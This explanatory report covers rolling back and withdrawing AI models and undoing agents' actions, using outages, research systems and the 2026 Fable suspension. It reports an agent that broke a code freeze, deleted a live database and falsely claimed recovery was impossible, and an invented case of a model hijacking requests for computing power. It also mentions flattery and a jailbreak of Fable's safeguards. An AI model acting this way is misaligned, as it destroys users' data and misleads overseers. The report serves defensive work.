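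These times are all far below 24 hours because they are for one machine or a few. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers and can spare only 5% of them at a time. If each batch takes three minutes to reload and engineers watch it for ten minutes before continuing, the 20 batches take four hours and 20 minutes. Skipping the checks would cut this to an hour, but a mistake in the rollback would then reach everyone in about the same time.

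### The old model under the new prompt

Restoring the weights alone can leave a system running in a configuration that nobody has tested. Suppose a chatbot's old model tends to omit warnings, so its system prompt tells it to mention kidney disease to anyone who takes blood-pressure tablets. The new model gives this warning without a reminder, but its answers are too long, so engineers delete the reminder and add a 60-word limit. Each model does well with its own prompt, but restoring only the old weights would run the old model with the new prompt, which lacks the reminder.

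A week later, the new model turns out to invent doses. Engineers quickly restore the old weights but leave the new prompt in place. The old model now has a word limit and no reminder, so it gives the ibuprofen user a short, friendly answer that doesn't mention kidneys. The rollback may look like a success because the invented doses have stopped.

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of mismatch at Tursio, a company whose software turns business questions into database queries. Its prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, the model they were written for, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 sometimes failed to sort results by date when a user asked for a trend "over time", and GPT-4.5-preview added messages that Tursio's software couldn't read. After the team rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Tursio was moving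 to newer models, but a rollback can just as easily cause a mismatch, because the older model may depend on an instruction that has been removed.

A mismatch doesn't always do harm. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, had to replace the model behind a customer-service tool that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Two candidates could not reliably produce the format the tool needed, and another could do so only after the team added examples to the prompt. But when the team rewrote the prompt for one of the models that had passed, no new version was clearly better than the original. In an emergency, an operator might reasonably risk a mixed configuration after a quick test.

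Other parts of the system may also work only with the new version. A search index often stores each document as a list of numbers produced by a particular model. If the release replaced that model and rebuilt the index, the old version's searches may return irrelevant documents. Some systems store a user's preferences as a "soft prompt", a list of numbers trained for one model, and *Don't Start Over* (2026) explains that these lists become incompatible when that model is replaced. If the new version's drug database requires a list of medicines where the old one required a single name, the old model's requests will fail.

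Memories saved as ordinary text cause a different problem, because the restored version can still read them. If the faulty version saved the note "user can safely take ibuprofen", the restored version may rely on it. Going back to last week's copy of the memories would remove the note, but also everything users had asked the chatbot to remember since. It is better to label each memory with the version that wrote it, so engineers can find and check the suspect ones.

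The safest unit of rollback is the whole served configuration. The operator numbers each complete combination and stores all its parts together, so that in an emergency it can restore the combination by number instead of choosing parts. Restoring the exact old configuration isn't always right. If the operator has added a newer classifier to block a dangerous jailbreak since the old version was current, it will want to keep that classifier, and it should test the old model with it before it needs the combination. The operator also can't restore an outside company's tool, or a rented model that the supplier no longer offers.

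### Paying for machines that do nothing

Rollback is easy during a canary release, but it gets harder as more people are moved to the new version. If the new version has 5% of the traffic, the old version's machines have to absorb only that 5%. At 50%, they would have to take twice their current load, and after the full release there may be no machines left running the old version.

Keeping a complete second set of servers idle would solve this, but if each server cost $24 an hour, a duplicate set of 1,000 would cost about $4 million a week. A reserve of 100 servers would cost a tenth of that and could immediately take over the most sensitive traffic, such as medical questions. Alternatively, it could let engineers reload the other servers in batches of 10% instead of 5%, which would cut the reload time in the earlier example from four hours and 20 minutes to about two hours and ten minutes.

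Backup capacity that an operator plans to use may not be available in an emergency. On 20 October 2026, a data centre in Google's London region lost power, and traffic moved to neighbouring ones. According to Google Cloud (2026), the sudden demand filled much of their capacity, and some customers' attempts to move failed. Many customers had made the same plan and needed the same machines at once. An operator that intends to rent extra chips only when a rollback starts would run the same risk.

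Serving copies of a model through several cloud companies protects against the failure of one of them, but engineers then have to carry out each rollback several times, with different tools and chips. Anthropic's fix for its 2025 routing fault reached Amazon's platform two days after it reached Anthropic's own. The old version may also be unavailable in some regions. Only one of the five final candidates that Casey and colleagues considered was available in all four non-US regions they compared.

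### Faults that spread in seconds

A system that lets an operator change a setting everywhere at once can spread a fault just as quickly, as happened in outages at Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025. Neither outage began with a language model, but chatbot operators use similar systems to distribute prompts, routing rules and classifier thresholds.

*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), from the booking-software company Ventrata, reproduces Google's report on Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is allowed. On 29 May 2025 Google added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The faulty part of the code caused no problems during the release because it would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Google had not put the new code behind a feature flag.

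On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that triggered the crash.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Google had built a "red button" to switch off the new check. The button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. Most regions then began to recover, but in the large us-central1 region so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. Recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a log kept by a monitoring service, lists the incident as lasting seven hours and 27 minutes, because some products took longer to recover than Service Control did.

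Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attack. One of its tools uses machine learning to estimate whether a visitor is a bot. The tool relies on a file of traits, which Cloudflare regenerated every few minutes and sent to its entire network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates. According to Cloudflare (2025), the file normally listed about 60 traits and the software had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, and the software crashed.

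An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' traffic began to fail. But the database change had reached only some machines, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. By 13:37 they were working on restoring an earlier file, and at 14:30 they had sent it everywhere. Most traffic was disrupted for about three hours, and everything was back to normal at 17:06, more than five and a half hours after the start. Cloudflare later put the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with its own timeline.

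Some customers on older Cloudflare software saw no errors. Instead, the bot-detection tool gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. A chatbot's safety classifier could also fail without producing errors, by blocking every medical question or none.

Less than three weeks later, a kill switch caused another outage. On 5 December Cloudflare was gradually releasing a protection against a newly discovered security flaw when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They turned the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. Nobody had used this kill switch on that type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted around 25 minutes and affected websites accounting for about 28% of its traffic.

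### Releasing settings in stages

These outages support the rule that an operator should release settings in stages, as it does code. Cloudflare already sent new software to its own staff first, then to growing shares of customers, and reversed it automatically if something went wrong. It admitted in *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing further outages, that it had not done the same for settings. Anthropic had a similar problem in August 2025, when a routine change in traffic routing greatly increased the number of misrouted requests.

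By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a tool that releases most internal settings gradually, monitors for problems and restores the previous settings if necessary. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Cloudflare believes these changes would have prevented both outages, though only another bad file would really test that.

Staged release doesn't catch a fault if the conditions that trigger it never occur during the early stages, as Google's code release shows. It also doesn't cover every combination of versions. In October 2025, Microsoft's Azure Front Door service failed for eight and a half hours although it had staged releases and a saved working configuration. According to paddo, two versions of the control software processed valid settings and produced a result that exposed a hidden bug, and Microsoft had no test that used both versions together.

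Emergency switches have to be fast, and a two-day soak period would be too long if a chatbot were telling people how to make a nerve agent. The rule can still apply to them, because a few minutes of staging would often be enough. In December, Cloudflare's alarm came three minutes after the faulty setting went out. If the setting had first gone to 1% of servers for five minutes, only about 0.3% of traffic would have failed before engineers could stop it. An operator could reserve the instant route for returning to a complete configuration that has recently worked, or for switching off a function in a way that it has practised.

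### When software decides to roll back

Automatic rollback saves the time people would otherwise spend looking for the cause before reversing a change. In Cloudflare's November outage, detection took three minutes and the search for the cause took about two hours. Software that compared servers with the old and new files could have restored the old file without knowing why the new one was bad. But it would have had to treat the file as a release, because if it had tracked only programs, it might have withdrawn one that hadn't caused the fault.

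A system that reverses changes this quickly will sometimes reverse sound ones. The payments company Stripe released changes to its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of them, about 18%, according to paddo. Stripe did not disclose how many were false alarms. If a fifth were, Stripe delayed about four sound changes a week, which a payments company can tolerate. Reversing a chatbot by mistake is more disruptive, because millions of people may notice a different tone or lose a useful ability, and some will be in the middle of a conversation.

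Operators can reasonably let software reverse a release when the signal is clear, such as a jump in crashes, unreadable output or refusals of harmless test questions. When quality is in doubt, the software can stop the release from growing and alert a person, who decides whether, for example, shorter answers justify a few more errors. The operator should also prevent the software from releasing the rejected version again as soon as the figures improve, because they will improve once users are back on the old version.

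### Practising with a faulty version

An operator can test its rollback by releasing a deliberately broken version. arc42, a project that publishes guidance on software design, suggests a version that produces errors on 5% of requests. The automatic checks should reject it before it passes the first stage. A separate drill should confirm that traffic returns to the old version within a set time, such as 60 seconds.

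A rollback drill for a medical chatbot is too easy if the test version produces server errors. A better test version would answer fluently but omit a kidney warning in one reply out of 20. Engineers should send it invented questions so that the drill doesn't give real users bad medical advice. If the checks let this version through, the operator learns that the same fault in live use would not have triggered a rollback.

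The drill should also begin from a realistic state. Returning to the old version after ten minutes is easy because the new one has saved little data. After a week, it may have saved thousands of memories in a new format, and arc42 warns that changes to shared data can damage what the old version reads. The team could rehearse on a copy of the system that contains a week of invented conversations, then check both the old version's answers and how long the rollback takes.

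Staff also need to practise using emergency access. During Cloudflare's outages, its own security systems blocked some engineers from the tools they needed. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that had failed. The company has since given staff backup access to 18 important services. On 7 April 2026, it held a drill with more than 200 employees; previously, only a handful of people had been allowed to use the emergency access.

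## Can the actions of an AI agent be undone?

Returning an agent to an older model changes only its future actions. The emails it has sent and the payments it has made remain with their recipients. The operator has to deal with each action separately, and how much can be recovered depends on the kind of action and on what the operator prepared beforehand.

For example, a company that manages flats might use an agent to arrange repairs. The tenant of flat 12 reports a broken boiler. The agent edits the repair schedule, opens a ticket with a heating contractor, pays a $300 deposit and sends a confirmation email. But it has confused flat 12 with flat 21. The schedule and the ticket name the wrong flat, the contractor has a deposit for the wrong job, and the tenant of flat 21 has received an email listing the days when flat 12 will be empty.

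### Four kinds of action

| Kind of action | Example | What the operator can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasable from a saved copy | Editing the schedule | Restore the earlier file | Decisions that people made from the wrong schedule |
| Reversible by a built-in operation | Opening the ticket | Cancel it | A cancelled ticket in the contractor's records |
| Offset only by a compensating action | Paying the deposit | Ask for a refund | A fee, and days without the money |
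| Irreversible | Sending the email | Apologise and warn the tenant of flat 12 | A stranger knows when the flat is empty |

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, sorts actions into three classes: reversible, compensatable and irreversible. It helps to split the reversible actions into those undone by restoring a saved copy and those undone individually. Restoring a saved copy of a schedule also removes whatever other people have changed since, such as five appointments a colleague added after the agent's edit, whereas cancelling a ticket affects only that ticket.

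An action can move from one kind to another. The company can cancel the ticket for free until the contractor sets out, but after that it may owe a call-out fee. The kind also depends on the agent's access. An agent with ordinary access to a mailbox may be unable to recover an email it has deleted. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the agent's software could copy each email before deleting it, which would make the deletion erasable.

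### Preparing for the wrong flat

The easiest preparation is to save a copy of the schedule before the agent starts. Agents that use a whole computer need a larger copy, because they also install programs and change settings. DAPLab's *StateFork give agents a rewind button* (2026) presents two free tools from Columbia University that save and restore the entire computing environment, so an agent can try something and go back.

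A saved copy of the agent's computer doesn't include the contractor's ticket system or the bank. If the operator restores a copy made before the payment, the agent will have no record of having paid and may pay again. The operator should therefore keep the list of outside actions somewhere the restore won't overwrite.

The operator can set the mail software to hold each email for ten minutes before sending it. The email can be deleted during the hold, but only if somebody checks in time. A manager who looks at the agent's work once an hour has about a one-in-six chance of looking during the hold. An automatic check that compares the recipient with the person who reported the fault takes a second and would catch this particular mistake every time.

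A spending limit caps how much money the operator might have to ask for back, although it doesn't recover any. Limiting the total matters more than limiting each payment. With a limit of $500 per payment, an agent stuck in a loop could pay 20 deposits of $300, or $6,000 in total. A daily limit of $1,000 would stop it after three deposits.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose each of the other three steps has a 5% chance of failing in a way that reveals a mistake, for instance because the contractor has no boiler on record for flat 21. If the agent sends the email first, 14% of tasks (1 − 0.95³) will reveal a mistake after the email has gone. If it sends the email last, it can stop before sending it in all of those cases. Sending it last isn't always possible, since the tenant may have to agree to a date before anyone can book the contractor.

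With these preparations, a manager who notices the mix-up during the hold can restore the schedule, cancel the ticket and delete the email, but getting the $300 back still depends on somebody else's goodwill.

### The Replit database

In a well-known case from July 2025, an AI agent wrongly said that no saved copy of a database existed. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the whole live database. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

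According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live database while developing the app, and it ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. His order to freeze was only text in a conversation, and the agent could still delete the data.

The agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which may just mean Lemkin started the rollback himself. The posts The Register quotes don't give the number of records he recovered or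 mention whether he lost any newer data.

The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. This may explain the agent's false statement about recovery, but not the deletion. A user who had believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand. Operators should give users a restore function that works without the agent, and tell them about it outside the agent's messages.

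Masad promised to separate development from live data automatically, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent only plans. Replit's *Development and production* now states that the agent's sessions connect to a development database, so later development work doesn't directly change live data. This protects the data much better than telling the agent in capital letters to freeze changes. Replit's *Data recovery* describes how to restore live data to an earlier moment, up to seven days back on the Core plan. That may be too short for a fault that nobody notices quickly. Five of the seven faults that OpenAI and Anthropic described lasted more than a week.

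Restoring a backup also carries a risk, because users who pick the wrong one need Replit's support staff to recover the replaced data. Previewing the backup first is safer. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit's apps, describes a preview that opens the old data as a separate branch without changing the live database. Both companies are describing their own products, and their descriptions don't show how often a restore succeeds.

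Someone who runs an agent on a personal computer may have no such history. Vanlightly recounts that, a few days after Lemkin's loss, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was just trying it out.

### Building undo into the agent's software

Patil and colleagues proposed GoEX in 2024 as a general system for undoing agents' actions. Their main idea was that people find it easier to judge a result than to check a proposed command. The agent therefore acts first, and the user then keeps or undoes the result.

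GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. In "versioning", the database treats the change as unfinished until the user confirms it. This is reliable, but it can make other users wait. In "reversal", the change takes effect immediately and a language model writes a command to undo it. Other people can keep working, but the undo command may be wrong. If the agent sets every deposit to $300, for example, no command can restore the old amounts unless someone has stored them. GoEX therefore tries the command and its reversal on a small artificial database first.

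For outside services such as the messaging app Slack, GoEX keeps a list of which reversals have worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of action, which is tolerable for a chat message but not for a large payment. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the agent to actions whose reversals they have supplied themselves.

When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the damage by giving the agent passwords only for services mentioned in the user's request. It finds these services by searching the request for their names, so a request to "email the tenant, but don't use Slack" would presumably give the agent the Slack password as well. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements of how well it works.

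Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measured the value of undo in a narrower setting. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. It scores the severity of a fault as

*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* is the number of broken service guarantees, *L* is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* set how much each counts. An agent tries a repair of up to 20 commands. If severity is no higher afterwards, STRATUS keeps the result. Otherwise, it reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises severity from 15 to 30, and undoing it brings severity back to 15. STRATUS rejects commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, for instance by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

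Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed attempts before retrying. It solved three when it retried without undoing them, and two when it had only a single attempt. Failed repairs often made the next one harder. The sample is small, but the difference is large. The full system averaged about 14 minutes per problem, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt.

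STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in another set, ITBench, but this result is less impressive because in eight ITBench problems the artificial fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected programs. Restarting often would not fix a real hardware defect or wrong setting.

The guarantee that severity never ends up higher depends on undo restoring the earlier state exactly and on nobody else making changes during the repair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo isn't practical for every change, particularly one that involves outside systems. The severity score also counts only what the operator monitors, so in principle a repair that switched off an alarm would look like an improvement.

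### When the agent can't tell whether it paid

To undo a payment, the operator first has to know that it happened. Suppose an agent makes a $300 payment and the bank processes it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives the same error message as if the payment had failed. If it tries again, it may pay twice.

Sah and colleagues ran simulated office tasks in pairs, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. With software that simply retries after an error, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 389 of 480 normal runs. It recovered from the lost confirmation in only 82 of those 389 cases (21%), and 315 of the 480 runs with a lost confirmation produced a duplicate action. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, recovered in 22% of cases. Two much smaller open models recovered in 43% with the same retry method, so a more capable model isn't necessarily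 safer when a confirmation is lost.

A standard remedy is an idempotency key, a code that the software attaches to each request so that a server receiving the same code twice acts only once. This works only if the server recognises the codes, and only three of the 12 test tasks used services that did. With keys, the two commercial models recovered in 33% of cases. When the researchers added support for keys to all 12 tasks, recovery rose to 97%, with no duplicates. A local journal of the agent's actions made almost no difference, because it couldn't show whether the bank had carried out the request.

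With only 12 tasks, the exact percentages are uncertain, and the margin of error for Gemini's 21% runs from 3% to 44%. The services were imitations, and each run had only one fault. The models also ran inside the researchers' own software, so the experiment doesn't show how well the undo functions of commercial products work. But the jump from 33% to 97% is strong evidence that operators should choose services that recognise repeated requests rather than simply wait for better models.

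### Stopping an agent that is still working

Closing the chat window may not stop an agent. An agent arranging a repair, for example, could have a payment in progress, a reminder scheduled for 8 a.m. and two sub-agents (agents it started to do parts of the job) comparing contractors on other servers. A kill switch has to deal with all of these.

The operator should first block new actions at the point where the agent's requests leave the operator's systems. It then has to end the running steps or let them finish, and revoke the agent's credentials (the passwords and access codes that other services accept). Some services can't cancel an access code before it expires. If such a code lasts an hour, a sub-agent's copy could still work for most of that hour.

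Scheduled jobs need separate attention because other companies may hold them. A bank will still pay a standing order after the operator has switched off every server that ran the agent. Sub-agents can also start sub-agents, so if the main agent starts five and each of those starts five more, there are 31 agents to find. The search is much easier if every agent and request carries the same task number. Patil and colleagues suggested a similar identifier in 2024, so that services could recognise an agent's actions and perhaps roll them back.

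The operator also needs its own credentials for undoing the agent's actions. If the agent's account is the only one that can cancel the ticket, revoking its access too early leaves the wrong booking in place.

Stopping an agent halfway can do more harm than letting it finish. In another of the STRATUS examples, an agent takes every copy of a faulty service offline, installs a fix and starts three copies again. Severity rises from 15 to 22 while the service is off, and falls to 11 at the end. Someone who sees severity rising and stops the agent at 22 leaves customers with no service.

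Half-finished work is also hard to repair automatically. Sah and colleagues interrupted four kinds of task partway through a change. Retrying, idempotency keys and a local journal failed in every case. Checking the state of the system before retrying worked in 26% of cases, all from one task. In another task, which used the version-control program Git, the interrupted attempt left a lock file that blocked every later attempt.

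An operator therefore needs one control that stops the agent at the next safe point and another that stops it immediately. The immediate stop is right when each further step adds harm. If the agent is sending private details to 5,000 tenants, stopping after 300 is better than finishing.

Robots also need a safe stopping point, because an arm that loses power may drop what it is holding. Qin and colleagues simulated upgrades to a robot arm's skills. Before activating each new version, they checked that the old one would still load and that the robot could abort safely. They then disturbed the robot with sensor noise, delayed movements and unfamiliar object positions. Rollback returned it to a safe, working state in about 80% of attempts. They estimate that this would have fallen to 58% without the advance check, but they calculated that figure from existing records rather than rerunning the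 full experiment. Even a successful rollback restores only the robot's earlier skill and cannot undo physical damage, such as a glass that the faulty version broke.

### Do approval prompts defeat the purpose?

People use agents to save time, and an agent that keeps asking for permission saves much less. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety, accepts that safeguards can make agents less useful or more expensive. If the repair agent takes 200 actions a day and a manager spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 100 minutes a day. The manager will probably also stop reading the prompts carefully long before the last one.

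An agent doesn't need to ask for approval before most actions. If only ten of 200 actions are irreversible or expensive, approving those ten takes five minutes. The agent can freely edit a schedule, for example, when the operator has a saved copy. Replit's separate development database also reduces the need for supervision because the agent can't reach live data.

Undo can also make an agent more useful. STRATUS repaired more faults because it could return to a clean state after a failed attempt and try again, without anyone approving each command. Patil and colleagues favour checking an agent's results over checking its process, though they concede that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report. Checking afterwards is also too late if the agent has already sent an email that discloses when someone is away.

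How much harm a delay does depends on the message. A confirmation of a boiler appointment can go out ten minutes late without harm, but a warning about a gas leak has to go out at once. The operator could exempt such warnings from the hold if they use a fixed text and go to everyone in the building, because the agent then has little opportunity to get them wrong.

The objection is strongest for agents whose main work is irreversible, such as those that answer customers by email. Holding every reply for approval would leave the staff with nearly as much reading as before. An operator might instead let the agent send routine replies and hold those that mention money, health or another customer. If that rule held 30 of 1,000 emails a day, the staff could read them properly, but some of the other 970 would contain mistakes that nobody could take back.

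## What happens when a whole model has to be withdrawn?

Withdrawing a whole model takes away something that people and companies have chosen and may be unable to replace, whereas a rollback replaces a bad version with a better one. An operator therefore has good reason to try a milder measure first, but it is useful only if it removes the danger and the operator can enforce it.

### From a blocked account to a full shutdown

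*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible responses into five groups. It focuses mainly on catastrophic dangers that tests before release missed, such as a model's ability to help someone design a disease.

| Response | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or admit only approved ones | People who use the model through another company's product are hard to identify |
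| Limit how often people use it | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Misuse slows down but may continue |
| Limit what it can do | Filter its answers, or shorten the text it can read | Longer prompts stop working, and extra training may only steer the model away from a dangerous ability it still has |
| Limit what people use it for | Ban it from high-stakes work, or cut off its web browsing | The operator must know what customers are doing |
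| Shut it down | Remove it from sale, cut the power or destroy the copies | Customers' products break, which in some industries could cost lives |

An operator can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and some users run agents that try to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the lower limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it again several months later, once it has identified the people responsible.

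O'Brien and colleagues want operators to decide before an emergency which findings will trigger which response and who can order it. They also want operators to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human, with customers whose services affect people's safety.

In another invented case, about 15% of a model's answers suddenly have nothing to do with the questions at 1 a.m. The operator has set an automatic limit of 3%, so its software cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the night team has concluded that something is hijacking requests. The chief executive is asleep, but the written plan lets the team's leader shut the model down. Engineers later discover that the model was redirecting the requests to get more computing power.

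Contracts can discourage a shutdown. A guarantee of 99.9% availability allows only about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so an operator bound by one may be tempted to bring a dangerous model back too soon. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for emergencies. This would reduce the operator's legal risk, but customers' products would still stop working.

Competition also makes companies reluctant to withdraw models, because customers may move to a less careful rival. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Few businesses could have depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would be more hesitant to withdraw models built into many other products.

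Some of the milder measures are now common practice. For example, Anthropic filters Fable's answers and limits Mythos to approved organisations, and cloud companies announce models' retirement dates and suggest replacements. Plans for emergencies are less developed. On 30 June 2026, after the US government had forced it to withdraw two models, Anthropic announced that it was creating a team to monitor reports of serious jailbreaks around the clock. It was also drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

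### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Within days of the launch of Fable and Mythos on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before providing either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere (Bloomberg, 2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never before applied export controls to AI models and access to them. The law firm Steptoe explains that US rules treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export to that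 person's home country. The order therefore covered a French programmer in Chicago as well as one in Paris, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Anthropic's other models stayed available. GitHub (2026) removed Fable from its programming assistant, Copilot, the same day but kept Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the shutdown as the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

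The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic, in a letter, to give Mythos to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July with a new safety classifier, after being unavailable for 19 of its first 22 days. Mythos remained limited to roughly 100 US organisations, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

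The cloud platforms restored Fable separately. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a tester got an answer from Fable through Amazon's platform on 1 July, using a route that sends requests to servers in the United States. Two other routes failed, one with server and settings errors and the other with a message that the model did not exist. Customers who used those routes may have had to wait longer or change their software.

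### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government's letter warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a copy quoted by Freifeld for Reuters. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Officials also told Fox Business that the workaround gave Fable users the full hacking abilities of Mythos (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

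A senior official also told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and had not taken the government's request for fixes seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. The source said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Neither person is named, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

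Anthropic disputed the severity from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The company argued that recalling models over such a narrow bypass would stop almost all releases of leading models, because no company can prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic later found in tests that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

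These tests are good evidence that a weaker model than Fable could have produced the specific results in Amazon's report. They don't show what the same technique might have extracted from Fable with harder programs and more attempts. Anthropic adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that issued the order, tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

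The public record favours Anthropic's view of the bypass, but most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published its order. S&P Global (2026) reports that a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. The government could have had evidence it didn't disclose.

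### Why Americans lost access too

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them among its users. An internet address suggests where someone is and a payment card suggests where they bank, but neither establishes their nationality.

An approximate check would not have been enough. Suppose a service has 200 million users, half of them foreign nationals, and a check stops 99% of the foreign nationals. A million would still get in, and each could count as an unlicensed export. Inspecting everyone's passport would be more accurate, but no company could do it in one evening. Anthropic also sells access to companies that build its models into their own products, and it may know little about those companies' users.

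An operator can restrict access only by conditions it can check when the restriction takes effect. If it knows which company an account belongs to but not who is using the account, it can only admit or exclude whole companies.

Mythos returned to its first users on 26 June because the condition for access changed. Lutnick's letter listed approved organisations and explicitly included their foreign employees, so Anthropic could check a customer against the list without knowing each employee's citizenship. This may also be why Mythos came back before Fable, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards. Mythos had a short list of known customers, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

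In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Steptoe says international firms might have to give employees access to a tool based on citizenship instead of job. An operator that checked everyone's nationality in advance could respond to a similar order more precisely. But it would have to store millions of identity records, which thieves might steal, and turn away people without the right documents. It seems more sensible to verify organisations and check individuals only for the most dangerous functions.

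The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only with physical chokepoints, as when inspectors track goods by serial number. Fable had a chokepoint because every request went through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. That made it possible to cut off all users quickly, but not to cut off only the people the order covered.

### What customers lose

How much a withdrawal disrupts a customer depends largely on whether they have an alternative. Copilot users could switch to another Claude model the same day. Customers whose software used only Fable had to rewrite part of it or wait, without knowing for how long. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026), TeakCharge founder Alex Szabo advised companies to "plan a second model into the contract".

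This problem is probably worse than Fable's withdrawal suggests, because Fable had been public for only three days. Most customers had been using something else the week before and could go back to it. A model that companies had used for two years would be much harder to replace, because they would have written prompts for it, trained staff to use it and perhaps deleted the software it replaced.

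People can also become attached to a model. According to Blockchain.News, OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o during the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users complained, and withdrew it again in February 2026. We can't tell from the complaints how many people were attached to it, but even one in 1,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 would be half a million.

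The warmth that people missed in GPT-4o may have been hard to separate from the flattery that made it risky. Keeping the model would expose users to more flattery, but removing it overnight could distress those who relied on it most. OpenAI brought it back after withdrawing it, which gave users about six more months to adjust. OpenAI could do this only because it still had the weights and enough machines to run them.

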